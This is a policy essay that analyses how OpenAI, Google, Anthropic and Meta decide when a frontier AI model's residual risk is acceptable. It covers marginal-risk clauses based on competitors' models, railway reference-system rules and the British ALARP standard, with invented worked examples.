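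OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, set a more definite limit than the current one. It rated models as Low, Medium, High or Critical, and OpenAI could deploy a model only if its rating with safeguards in place was Medium or lower. The 2025 version dropped Low and Medium, which OpenAI said played no operational part in its work. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, argues that the lower levels had helped people compare models and think about how dangerous each one was. Dropping them also removed the named limit on a model's risk after mitigation. Medium was only a verbal category, but a reviewer who rated a model High with safeguards in place had to block its release, whereas under the current wording the reviewer has to decide what is sufficient.

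OpenAI's newer Frontier Governance Framework adds a promise of "appropriate safety margins". A bridge designed for twice its expected load has a margin that others can check, because load and strength are measured on the same scale. OpenAI's only example of a margin is that it has treated models as having crossed a capability threshold when it could not rule this out. This is sensible protection against underestimating a model, but it provides no margin for overestimating the safeguards, which is the error that matters most once the company knows the model is dangerous.

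The same document also improves on the older one by committing OpenAI to write down why it considers a model's risks acceptable, including the foreseeable conditions under which that justification may no longer hold. For the pathogen model, one such condition might be the publication of a universal jailbreak. If the company recorded this in advance, its staff would have a clear reason to reopen the decision when such a jailbreak appeared, even though the document doesn't make the acceptance lapse automatically.

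Google relies more openly on proportionality. It explains in a note to its acceptance rules that a mitigation should be proportionate to the expected impact of the model's risk, "thus balancing safety with innovation". Google applies this reasoning in its security recommendations. It considers higher levels of security probably not worth the harm to innovation for models that greatly help cyberattackers, partly because defenders can use automation too. For models that could fully automate AI research, it recommends exceptional security even if the harm to innovation is substantial.

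Proportionality is a reasonable guide to how much effort to put into safeguards, but it doesn't determine how much risk remains. If one model is ten times as dangerous as another and Google spends ten times as much on safeguards for it, the spending is proportionate. The more dangerous model could still have much more residual risk, because a classifier with ten times the budget will not necessarily miss a tenth as many attacks.

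### Circular wording

Some of the standards define acceptability circularly. Google will deploy a model that has reached a misuse threshold only after an internal body finds the residual risk acceptable. The company explains that it will consider mitigations adequate if they have reduced the increase in likelihood of harm "to an acceptable level", but this explanation doesn't specify which level is acceptable.

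Google does say that it considers how much a deployment increases the likelihood of harm. It also lists relevant evidence, such as red-teaming results, the number of people with access, and how often people have attempted similar misuse. A reviewer therefore knows that opening the pathogen model to a few trusted laboratories should count as less risky than opening it to everyone. But Google doesn't state the largest increase it would accept.

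OpenAI's wording is similarly circular. Under the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI cannot release a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels unless further measures "sufficiently minimize risk". The Preparedness Framework explains sufficient safeguards partly through example claims a developer might make, such as that monitoring will catch malicious users within "an acceptable time frame" and before they reach an "unacceptable scale of harm". The framework leaves the company to define both the time frame and the scale.

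A defender of this wording could point out that the law also uses vague standards, such as the requirement that drivers take reasonable care. Courts apply that standard to one case after another and publish their reasons, so drivers and their insurers gradually learn what it requires. Companies could clarify "acceptable" in the same way if they published their determinations in enough detail for outsiders to compare them. Even then, AI developers would be applying their own standards to their own products, whereas drivers are judged by an independent court.

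### Weighing benefits

Google's acceptance rules explicitly allow a model that has reached a dangerous capability level to meet the security condition if Google judges that the benefits of releasing its weights openly outweigh the risks. Under the rules for misuse, this exception applies only to security, so Google would still have to find that deployment mitigations had brought the risk of harm to an acceptable level, which is difficult for a model that anyone can download.

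If a company weighs benefits, the level of risk it accepts can vary with how useful the model is. Suppose the pathogen model is also the best available tool for designing vaccines. The company might accept 0.08 additional attacks a year for that model but refuse the same risk for one that mostly writes advertising. This seems right in principle, and a fixed limit would treat both models the same.

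Weighing benefits also makes the decision easier to manipulate, because Google's acceptance rules don't specify whose benefits count or how to compare them with deaths. The company earns money from a successful product, while the victims of an epidemic may never have used it. OpenAI's list of evidence that safeguards are sufficient doesn't include benefits. Its leaders could still consider benefits in the final decision, but the Safety Advisory Group cannot find a safeguard sufficient merely because the product would be valuable.

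### Capability thresholds in place of risk limits

Most frameworks state their capability thresholds far more precisely than their limits on risk. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers use the thresholds in place of those limits.

Google substitutes capability for risk in its first acceptance rule. If a model has reached none of the company's capability levels, Google considers it acceptable for further development and deployment, reasoning that it should lack the abilities needed to contribute substantially to serious harm. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework makes the same substitution partly through its terminology. The company reviews "risk tiers" when deciding whether to accept residual risk, but the tiers describe capabilities. Tier 2 for biological and chemical weapons has almost the same wording as the High capability threshold in the Preparedness Framework, and both concern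 a model that gives a novice meaningful help with a known threat.

This can lead a company to examine one model at length but let through another that is more dangerous in use. Take the same 200 novices a year as before, each with a 0.1 per cent chance of success without help. Suppose a weaker model falls just short of the threshold and raises their chance to 0.3 per cent. If the company releases it with no special safeguards, it adds 0.4 successful attacks a year. That is five times the 0.08 added by the stronger model, which is above the threshold and therefore has safeguards.

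Google reduced this problem in version 3.1 by adding Tracked Capability Levels, which are lower thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe. A biological model that reached one would need a residual risk assessment before external deployment. Capabilities below these levels would still go unexamined.

Thresholds also don't show how risks add up. Google sets its levels separately for biological and similar weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and AI research and misalignment. Suppose a company accepted a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of catastrophe in each of four areas. If the risks were independent, the yearly chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 4 in 1,000 for one model and about 4 in 100 for ten such models. Anthropic's Risk Reports partly show the total for a single company, since they cover all its deployed models together, but no company's framework can set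 a limit for the whole industry.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, published in December 2025, tried to measure the size of such gaps by scoring twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria covered how companies identify, analyse, evaluate and treat risks, and how they govern that process. Total scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52 per cent. One of the most common failures was the lack of a quantitative risk tolerance, meaning a stated probability and severity of harm that the company would not exceed.

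The scores apply to frameworks that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have since revised or supplemented. They also measure what companies wrote down, so a careful developer with a thin document would score badly. The method comes from established industries and rests on the assumption that AI companies should be able to do what those industries do, which the companies dispute.

### Why the companies avoid numbers

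Companies mainly defend the lack of numerical limits by saying that the science doesn't yet support them. Google writes that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis" because the science of AI risk assessment is still developing. OpenAI now wants structured safety documentation before any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning continues. In its guidelines for such runs, it treats full safety cases as an aspiration. It also doubts there that it can make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that nobody predicted in detail.

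Anthropic's first policy included a numerical rule that the company couldn't apply properly. The rule was a sixfold scaling buffer, intended to ensure that a model wouldn't cross a dangerous threshold between rounds of tests. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, it found that tests in one area had not been designed to establish this buffer. Staff could not predict the buffer with confidence using the techniques they had, so they relied on observation and rough predictions. Anthropic concluded that its policies needed more flexibility. In February 2026 it also acknowledged that ruling out an important threshold for automated AI research required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like".

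This defence is a strong argument against deciding releases by comparing a single estimate with a single limit, because the estimate depends heavily on the assumed number of attackers.

The defence is weaker as a reason for stating no limit at all. A company can decide what probability of catastrophe it would accept, even though science may not yet be able to measure the actual probability. OpenAI has already made part of that decision by defining severe harm in deaths and dollars. It could add the highest yearly probability of such harm it would accept, then stay well below that figure to allow for uncertainty in its estimates. A public limit would at least let outsiders argue about whether it was too high. It would also expose the company to criticism and perhaps to legal claims, which may be another reason for leaving it out, although the frameworks offer no evidence either way.

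In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (The Vanguard USA, *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric*, 2026). Lower values mean better predictions. On OpenAI's internal test, GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Pachocki associates values below 0.8 with transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity. Developers would commit not to cross an agreed value until their ability to understand and monitor models had reached a concrete milestone.

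Pachocki concedes that developers use different data, that perplexity doesn't correspond directly to particular tasks, and that reasoning can make a model more capable without lowering its perplexity. Even a perfectly comparable measure would not distinguish a model with excellent safeguards from an equally capable one with none. A limit on perplexity could restrict how capable models become before monitoring improves, but each developer would still have to decide how much risk to accept from models within the limit.

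## Accepting risk because other models already pose it

A developer with no fixed limit on risk can still defend a release by comparing it with models that other companies have already released. If one of those models offers the same dangerous help, the developer can argue that its own release adds little risk, however large the residual risk is. This added risk, called marginal risk, depends on the baseline, which is the state of the world that the developer uses for comparison.

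Some baselines are uncontroversial. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) describes safety frameworks as especially valuable where a model offers more than existing tools do. A company that followed this advice wouldn't build special safeguards against help that any library provides. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief for the research nonprofit Centre for the Governance of AI, also finds such comparisons sensible in general, but it criticises the newer practice of using a competitor's model as the baseline. By October 2025, at least six developers' frameworks referred to this practice, explicitly or implicitly.

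### What the clauses allow

Google considers other companies' models when deciding whether misuse risk is acceptable. It reasons that releasing its own model externally probably adds little risk if publicly available models "are similarly capable and have few mitigations". Google sets no special conditions for relying on this factor, so it doesn't have to verify the other model's safeguards to any stated standard or announce that the comparison affected its decision. For models that could automate AI research or act against their developer's intentions, Google lists other companies' models as a factor only when judging the security of the weights.

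OpenAI has a separate section on marginal risk in its 2025 framework. The section applies if another developer builds or releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, and OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" this. OpenAI may then adjust the safeguards it requires in that area, but only if:

- it judges that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
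- it publicly acknowledges the change;
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

These conditions are much stricter than Google's, but they don't apply when the Safety Advisory Group considers the risk from competitors' models in its ordinary review. The group judges that risk from public evidence of the competitors' safeguards, so a competitor's weak safeguards could change a decision without any announcement.

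Anthropic has broadened its clause. Under its 2023 policy, the company could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. From October 2024, it could lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that this "escape clause" was in a footnote. The opening of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), meanwhile, described a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without measures to keep risks "below acceptable levels".

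In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the implied promise to pause. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates marginal risk from absolute risk, its term for residual risk assessed without comparison to other developers. The policy requires Anthropic to analyse absolute risk for each threat in its Risk Reports and to acknowledge when that risk is significant, even if its models add little to the total.

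If Anthropic considers the industry-wide risk high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must also compare its models and safeguards with competitors' and explain how the comparison affected its assessment. It must set out any benefits of continuing and describe its efforts to warn the public and encourage regulation. If marginal risk plays "a major role" in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board, must approve the report in addition to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer.

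An appendix adds commitments for three competitive situations:

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment | Will it delay its own models? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and no competitor is close | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, while it believes it has a significant lead |
| All competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it does |
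| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

"Highly capable" here means able to speed up AI research dramatically, so the promises to delay don't cover a model that is dangerous only in biology. They also don't cover a race against a highly capable competitor with weak safeguards, which is when a company would be most tempted to argue from marginal risk. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, keeps the appendix. Anthropic writes there that a situation where a careful developer pauses while others continue with weak protections "has not yet arisen".

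According to Williams and colleagues, Meta's 2025 framework treats a model as critical only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur "without this particular model". Under a literal reading, if two models could each enable the same attack, neither is critical. Williams and colleagues find it unclear how Meta applies this definition.

### One competitor with weak safeguards

The clauses rely on an argument that runs roughly as follows:

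1. Another available model already has the dangerous capability, with weaker safeguards.
2. People who want to misuse the capability would use that model if they couldn't use this one.
3. Releasing this model therefore adds little harm.
4. A release that adds little harm is acceptable.

Suppose a competitor sells a model that is as capable as the pathogen model from the earlier examples but has safeguards that stop nobody. In practice, the developer would first have to establish that this is true. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can do so reliably, because companies struggle to assess even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards, it was still determining whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them. A competitor's published results may exaggerate what its model can do, and outsiders may not be able to see some of its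 safeguards.

This difficulty varies with the type of safeguard. The wide gap between models on FAR.AI's leaderboard is decent evidence that outsiders can detect large differences in refusals and classifiers. They can learn much less about how quickly a company bans accounts.

Whether attackers would switch matters more. In the invented figures used earlier, unrestricted help from the model adds 0.8 successful attacks a year. Let $s$ be the share of attackers who would use the competitor's model anyway, and $b$ the share of the others who get past this model's safeguards. The release then adds

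$$0.8\,(1-s)\,b$$

successful attacks a year. If every attacker would use the competitor's model, $s$ is 1 and the release adds nothing, with or without safeguards. If only half would, an unprotected release adds 0.4, while safeguards that stop 90 per cent of the remaining attackers cut this to 0.04. Good safeguards are still worth having unless nearly everyone would switch.

Williams and colleagues give several reasons why some attackers wouldn't use another model that already poses the same risk. Attackers may not know that the other model is dangerous, and may use a more famous one. Running a model from downloaded weights can take hardware and skill that a novice lacks. An attacker could also combine two models with different strengths and get further than with either alone, an effect that the formula leaves out.

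A release can be unacceptable even if most attackers would switch. If nine in ten would, releasing the model with no safeguards adds 0.08 successful attacks a year, the same number the well-protected model added when it had no competitor. A company that accepted 0.08 before would, by the same standard, have to accept dropping every safeguard now, even though the world would face one successful attack a year instead of 0.28. OpenAI's condition that it stay more protective than the competitor would rule this out. Google's clause sets no such minimum, so Google would have to use its own judgment to rule it out.

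The argument hardly works for unintended harm. Someone who gets dangerous medical advice from a chatbot did not seek out the least safe one, so if a second company weakens its protections, more people are exposed and harmed. Williams and colleagues extend this reasoning to loss of control, arguing that if one model has a 1 per cent chance of escaping human control, a second such model could roughly double the risk. Google's decision to leave competitors out of its deployment test for misalignment is therefore sound. OpenAI's clause doesn't distinguish between intended and unintended harm, although its first condition should prevent the company from using the clause where risks add up.

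### Several developers at once

When there are several developers, the argument is weak where it moves from "this model adds little risk" to "this risk is acceptable". A commenter on *marginal risk is bs*, a LessWrong forum essay, invented a scenario meant to show that one developer's marginal risk can be much smaller than its share of the total. Three developers each have an 80 per cent chance of building an AI powerful enough to kill everyone. The first such AI has a 10 per cent chance of being safe, and if it is safe, it prevents later disasters. The chance of catastrophe is 89.28 per cent with three developers and 86.4 per cent with two, so the third adds only 2.88 percentage points.

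The arithmetic is correct, but each of the three companies can make the same calculation. Their marginal risks sum to 8.64 percentage points, and none of them counts the other 80 or so. If a company could accept a 3 per cent risk of catastrophe, all three would go ahead.

Courts have faced this problem in asbestos cases. Williams and colleagues describe a worker employed at five mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine's operator could truthfully claim that its own precautions would not have prevented the cancer. Some jurisdictions hold all the operators liable anyway, because otherwise nobody would be held responsible for a harm they caused together.

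Developers may also release models one after another, measuring the risk each adds relative to the last. Suppose every company accepts a release that adds no more than 0.1 successful pathogen attacks a year, and eight companies each release a model that adds exactly 0.1. All eight models pass, but together they add 0.8 attacks a year, as much as one unprotected model. The second release would already have exceeded the limit if risk were measured against a baseline with no AI models. As the *marginal risk is bs* essay points out, a company can also stay within any limit on the risk added per release by making smaller changes in each one.

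*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* names the two kinds of comparison and finds that developers are inconsistent about which they use. Ziosi and colleagues contrast this with mature safety-critical industries, which mostly judge residual risk by criteria set in advance and against a stable baseline. They warn that total risk could rise undetected if the baseline shifts.

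A baseline with a fixed date prevents some of this drift. OpenAI defines its High threshold for biology by the help a model gives beyond the tools available in 2021. In version 3.4, Anthropic suggests the best models of 2023 as the comparison for its threshold on novel weapons. A competitor's release can't make a new model count as harmless under either definition. But these baselines only determine whether a model needs safeguards. OpenAI can still take competitors into account when it decides how strong the safeguards must be.

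OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than the competitor also limits the drift, but only among companies that make it. If two developers both kept the promise, neither could lower its safeguards below the other's, so neither would give the other a reason to weaken its own. A third company without such a rule could still weaken its safeguards repeatedly, and the other two could follow while staying slightly more protective. The least careful developer would then set the standard without anyone having judged its level of risk acceptable.

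### What one company's restraint achieves

Anthropic defends accepting this risk by arguing that the danger depends on what all developers do. In its view, if one company paused while others continued with weak protections, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Restraint also takes computing power. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 per cent.

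This is a serious argument for continuing to develop models, but a much weaker one for removing safeguards that already work, because a company can stay competitive and still block requests for help with pathogens. Anthropic largely accepts this distinction. It promises to maintain at least its current biological protections whatever competitors do, and uses the collective action argument mainly to avoid committing to stronger measures in future.

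Williams and Freund agree that the collective action problem is real. They prefer the new policy to one in which Anthropic kept its pledge to pause and then invoked the escape clause, because that would have rewarded the company for arguing that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. But they think a pause would have been a credible warning that might have moved governments to act, and that a report in which the company admits to high risk while defending a release won't have the same effect.

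OpenAI has since said that it paused training and testing of its most powerful models in September despite losing ground to competitors, according to *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*, from the Ukrainian news outlet РБК-Україна. This is evidence that a leading developer can pause despite competition, but not that the pause lowered the total risk, which also depends on what competitors did meanwhile. OpenAI argues that shared limits, like those its chief scientist proposed, would protect cautious companies from commercial harm. If everyone kept to such limits, developers would have little reason to include competitor clauses.

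Until then, publishing absolute risk is the most useful protection against the drift. In the example of the eight companies, a reader who saw only marginal figures would find eight acceptable releases, but one who also saw an estimate of the industry-wide total would learn that it was 0.8. Someone would still need the power to act on that figure, which no single developer has. Anthropic recommends that third parties decide whether the safety arguments of all relevant frontier developers are adequate.

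### The reference system in railway safety

Railway engineers also justify new systems by comparison, under stricter rules. European Union Regulation 402/2013 sets out a common method for assessing significant changes to a railway. One way for a company to show that a hazard is acceptable is to compare the new system with a reference system. The reference system must have proved acceptably safe in use, still qualify for approval today, and have similar functions and operating conditions to the new one. If the new system differs from the reference, the company must show that it is at least as safe. An independent body checks the assessment.

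The French principle GAMAB ("globalement au moins aussi bon", or "globally at least as good") is similar. Williams and colleagues cite it as the rule that a new transport system must not be more dangerous than "the existing state of the art". An engineer applying it would compare a new signalling system with a good existing one. Under the AI clauses, a developer may instead compare its model with the worst-protected model of similar capability.

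A competitor's weakly protected model would fail the railway test because nobody has found its risk acceptable. A reference system must also still qualify for approval, which would stop the drift, since an old system approved under looser rules couldn't be used to justify a new one. The railway company compares the whole risk of its system with the whole risk of the reference, so it can't defend a dangerous train by arguing that passengers would otherwise have taken another dangerous train.

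AI developers could adopt a version of this rule by using one of their own earlier models as the reference. OpenAI already expects most releases to reuse safeguards that it has tested on previous ones. The comparison would be fairly convincing for a small update released to the same kinds of customer. It would fail for a model with substantially greater abilities, because the functions would no longer be similar. The developer itself would also have accepted the earlier model's risk, without the independent check that the railway rule requires.

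## The ALARP standard and whether it fits AI safeguards

Under ALARP, a test used in British safety law, whoever creates a risk must keep reducing it until the burden of any further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The test doesn't require a similar system for comparison. Its legal basis is the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, which requires employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". *Ways of working principles to guide the application of ALARP and BAT*, a government guide for the nuclear industry, describes ALARP as the industry's everyday term for this duty.

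### Gross disproportion

The main authority on what "reasonably practicable" means is *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 Court of Appeal case about securing the roof and sides of a road inside a mine. Lord Justice Asquith described a pair of scales, with the risk on one side and the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble", on the other. The mine's owner could leave the risk in place only by showing that the sacrifice was in "gross disproportion" to it. Lord Justice Tucker added that the greater the risk, the less the cost should count.

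A precaution that costs £2 million and brings £1 million of benefit would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. Under *Edwards* the owner might still have to take it, because only a cost grossly larger than the benefit excuses inaction. The owner also carries the burden of proof, and does not meet it if the evidence leaves the comparison in doubt.

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces the 1974 Act in Great Britain, worked out the details in guidance for its inspectors. HSE uses the term "proportion factor" for the largest ratio of cost to benefit that a company must accept. It has no formula for this factor, but its *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* puts it at "upwards of 1", with higher values for greater risks. In June 2025 HSE was reviewing the inspectors' guidance, most of which dates from 2001.

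Under the guidance, a company may count the cost of installing and running a safety measure, and any productivity it loses as a direct result. It may not argue that it can't afford the measure or that the project would no longer be viable. If several options pass the test, it must choose the one that leaves the least risk, even if another is much cheaper.

An AI developer under these rules could count the computing cost of a classifier and probably the business it loses when the classifier blocks harmless questions. It could not justify dropping the classifier on the grounds that keeping it would make the model unprofitable. It would also struggle to argue that attackers would just use a competitor's model. In HSE's example, a railway operator that raises its fares doesn't have to consider whether some passengers will switch to cars, which are more dangerous, because it doesn't control that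 choice and can't predict its overall effect. HSE leaves such questions to the government.

### Good practice

Companies and inspectors rarely calculate the balance between risk and cost themselves. Inspectors usually compare a company's precautions with relevant good practice, such as official codes and guidance. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) assumes that whoever established the practice already struck the right balance. A factory that guards its machines in the approved way doesn't have to estimate how many injuries each guard will prevent.

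HSE warns that a precaution used throughout an industry may still not reduce risks far enough to count as good practice. It also expects the standard of good practice to rise as new technology makes better protection practicable. When no established practice covers a company's risks, the company needs to make its own explicit assessment. HSE considers this most likely for new hazards and major investments in safety.

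### The three regions

Weighing costs against benefits alone could let a very dangerous activity continue if every remaining precaution were ruinously expensive. HSE therefore combines the test with limits on risk. These limits originated in the inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. In his 1986 report, Sir Frank Layfield recommended that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable risk and said that public opinion should underlie the evaluation. HSE published its framework in 1988 and a general version, *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, in 2001. HSE says the framework's principles have not changed and that it still relies on them.

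| Region | Yearly risk of death to one person | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public | HSE rules the activity out whatever its benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons to keep it |
| Tolerable | Between those limits and 1 in a million | The company must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable and review it periodically |
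| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | HSE usually seeks no further action, but the company must still take any reasonably practicable precaution |

The figures are guidelines, and the upper limits seldom decide a case because risks in most industries are well below them. In construction, for example, about 1 worker in 21,000 died at work in 1999/2000. Some safety engineers distrust such figures altogether. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, object to the way industry uses them.

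HSE has a separate limit for accidents that kill many people at once. For a single major industrial site, it proposes that the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people is intolerable if the estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The figure comes from a study of the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. Parliament discussed the study's reports, and ministers judged the risk, after improvements, to be just tolerable. HSE cautions that the limit may not be valid for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium, so applying it to an AI model would be hard to justify.

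### What a monitoring layer is worth

Suppose a developer estimates a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that someone uses its model to cause a catastrophe. Another layer of monitoring would halve this to 1 in 20,000. These probabilities and the disproportion factor of 10 used below are invented.

The calculation also needs a value for preventing a death. In 2001 HSE used about £1 million, taken from road safety. The value measures what people will pay for small reductions in risk. If 100,000 people would each pay £10 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay £1 million to prevent one expected death. The calculation here uses £2 million, to allow roughly for the rise in prices and incomes since 2001. HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'* gives official values for 2024/25 and recommends testing how far a result depends on them, because they are so uncertain.

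If a catastrophe would kill $N$ people, the yearly benefit of the monitoring is

$$\left(\frac{1}{10{,}000}-\frac{1}{20{,}000}\right)\times N\times £2{,}000{,}000 = £100 \times N$$

With a factor of 10, the developer must install the layer unless it costs more than £1,000 a year for every death in the assumed catastrophe.

| Deaths in the catastrophe | Yearly benefit | Most the developer must spend each year |
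|---|---|---|
| 50 | £5,000 | £50,000 |
| 20,000 | £2 million | £20 million |
| 1 million | £100 million | £1 billion |

If the layer costs £20 million a year, the developer can reject it if they expect 50 deaths but must install it if they expect a million.

In practice the developer would have to consider a range of outcomes. Suppose that 99 per cent of catastrophes would kill 50 people and 1 per cent would kill a million. The average is about 10,000 deaths, nearly all of them from the rare extreme case, and the developer must spend up to about £10 million. That limit is too low to require the £20 million layer. If the extreme case makes up 3 per cent of catastrophes, the limit rises to about £30 million and the layer becomes compulsory. The developer could not determine from any safety test whether the right share is 1 per cent or 3 per cent.

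The upper limit gives equally unstable results. With 50 deaths, a frequency of 1 in 10,000 a year is half HSE's limit for a major industrial site, so the risk would be tolerable if the developer had taken every reasonably practicable precaution. For a million deaths, the limit has to be extrapolated. If the tolerable frequency fell in proportion to the number of deaths, it would be 1 in 100 million a year, and the model would be unacceptable with or without the extra monitoring.

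The limits on individual risk lead to the opposite conclusion. Spread evenly over eight billion people, a 1-in-10,000 chance of a million deaths gives each person a 1-in-80-million chance of dying, which is far inside the broadly acceptable region. HSE notes that a low average risk to individuals can still add up to a total that society won't accept. A limit for AI would therefore have to apply to the whole event.

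### Compared with the companies' wording

Like ALARP, OpenAI's "sufficiently minimize" and Google's "proportionate" standards allow some risk to remain and call for more effort where the danger is greater.

But neither company's wording sets a maximum risk that applies regardless of the benefits. OpenAI's halt on development at the Critical level comes closest, but it is temporary and depends on capability, not risk. Without a maximum, two reviewers in the earlier pathogen example could disagree about whether 0.08 additional attacks a year was low enough. If each attack killed at least 50 people and the reviewers adopted HSE's limit for industrial sites, 0.08 would be 400 times the limit, and they would have to agree that it was too high.

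The companies also don't have to show that the safeguards they rejected would have cost grossly more than they were worth. OpenAI can find its existing safeguards sufficient without considering what another would achieve. Google's proportionality rule would let it drop a safeguard whose cost slightly exceeded its estimated benefit, which ALARP would require it to keep.

One weakness of ALARP is that HSE accepts it could not reject a dangerous design if the "very essence or ethos of the business" depended on it. A developer whose whole purpose was to publish model weights might claim this exception, even though publication rules out some safeguards. HSE expects such situations to be rare, because a business can usually achieve its purpose in several ways, and it would still apply the upper limit on risk.

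### The argument for using it

Feakins and colleagues recommend ALARP for frontier AI to address the problem of extreme severity. The severity of an existential catastrophe seems infinite, so even a negligible probability of a model causing one does not make the expected harm small. They argue that ALARP eases this problem because it lets the person responsible for the risk deploy the system once further precautions would be grossly disproportionate.

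This argument doesn't work if the severity is infinite. Any reduction in the probability of an infinite harm has infinite value, so no finite cost could be disproportionate to it. The developer would have to keep adding safeguards and could never release the model. ALARP can produce a decision only if someone puts a finite figure on the harm, and the decision then depends heavily on that figure, as the monitoring example shows.

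Their case is stronger on which precautions a developer should consider, where the argument needs no estimate of probability. Safety engineers try to eliminate a hazard before controlling it, and HSE prefers the same order. For the pathogen model, the developer would first ask whether it could leave the most dangerous biology out of the training data. Feakins and colleagues doubt that anyone can remove all such material, because there is so much data. But a developer that had never considered removing some of it could hardly claim to have done everything reasonably practicable.

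ALARP also becomes stricter as safeguards improve, without anyone having to rewrite a framework. The UK AI Security Institute has tested some safeguards that take an expert hours to break. Once such safeguards were available at a reasonable cost, a developer with weaker ones would have to adopt them or show why it couldn't. HSE allows existing plants to remain more dangerous than new ones when improving them would cost too much. That allowance would matter less for AI models on a developer's own servers, where adding a better classifier is usually much easier than rebuilding a chemical plant.

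### Objections and replies

#### Unknown probabilities

The usual objection is that developers don't know the probabilities that ALARP requires them to compare, because their estimates depend on guesses about the number of attackers.

HSE often manages without such estimates. In 1993 it assessed crowd safety at Pinner Fair, an annual event on the edge of London that draws about 50,000 people. Its staff watched workers set up, run and dismantle the fair, then compared what they saw with codes of practice and similar events. They ranked the risks on a five-point scale from "very low" to "very high", without having to calculate the probability of a fatal crush. Simple changes to the layout and organisation could eliminate some hazards, and HSE found significant improvements a year later.

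For serious hazards with very uncertain probabilities, HSE constructs credible scenarios and makes assumptions about their likelihood and consequences. It may use the most likely bad case or the worst possible one, depending on how uncertain it is. A developer could similarly work out how much a safeguard would have to reduce risk to be justified. With a factor of 10 and a million possible deaths, the £20 million monitoring layer is worth installing if it lowers the yearly chance of catastrophe by at least 1 in a million. With 50 deaths, it would have to lower the chance by at least 2 in 100. Experts who can't estimate the probability of catastrophe may still agree on whether the monitoring would reduce it by that much.

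This reply is convincing for choosing between safeguards, but a developer still has to estimate the total remaining risk to know whether it is below an upper limit. When the scenarios range from 50 deaths to a million, the choice of scenario may determine the answer before anyone considers the safeguard.

#### Attackers who adapt

Engineers developed these methods mainly for accidents. Attackers look for ways around a new monitor, whereas corrosion doesn't adapt to pipe inspections. A layer that halves the risk when a company installs it may be useless six months later. In the million-death example, its benefit would then be £50 million in the first year instead of £100 million, and zero after that unless the company kept updating it.

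Feakins and colleagues point out that safety and security have historically been separate fields, and they criticise other writers for mixing them. The same caution applies to their own proposal, since deliberately misusing a model to make a pathogen is a security problem.

ALARP can account for attackers who adapt if the company treats it as a continuing duty. HSE expects companies to review tolerable risks periodically and to consider new knowledge and controls. For an AI safeguard, the company would include the cost of regular updates and count the benefit only for the period the safeguard was likely to work. Reviews would have to be much more frequent than in most industries because one published jailbreak can undo the protection in a day.

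#### Severity without a bound

Some AI researchers worry about outcomes far worse than a million deaths, including human extinction. A value derived from what people pay to avoid small risks on the road is a poor guide to such outcomes. Losing a whole society also means losing everything its members built and everyone who would have been born into it.

In such cases, HSE looks beyond the cost comparison and accepts that society may refuse a hazard whose consequences are "too extreme, however small the likelihood". This offers a better solution than the one Feakins and colleagues propose. Developers could use ALARP to decide how much to spend on safeguards against limited disasters, while a separate limit governed the worst outcomes. Someone would have to set that limit, and the history of Sizewell B and Canvey Island suggests that it should be a public decision. Developers would still need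 to show that an extremely unlikely event was unlikely enough to meet the limit, which brings back the problem of unknown probabilities.

#### Little settled good practice

Established industries meet the ALARP standard mostly by following good practice, but AI has little of it. Ziosi and colleagues find no stable scientific consensus on managing the risks of frontier AI, because the technology changes so quickly. They also find that emerging safety practices often conflict with established risk management.

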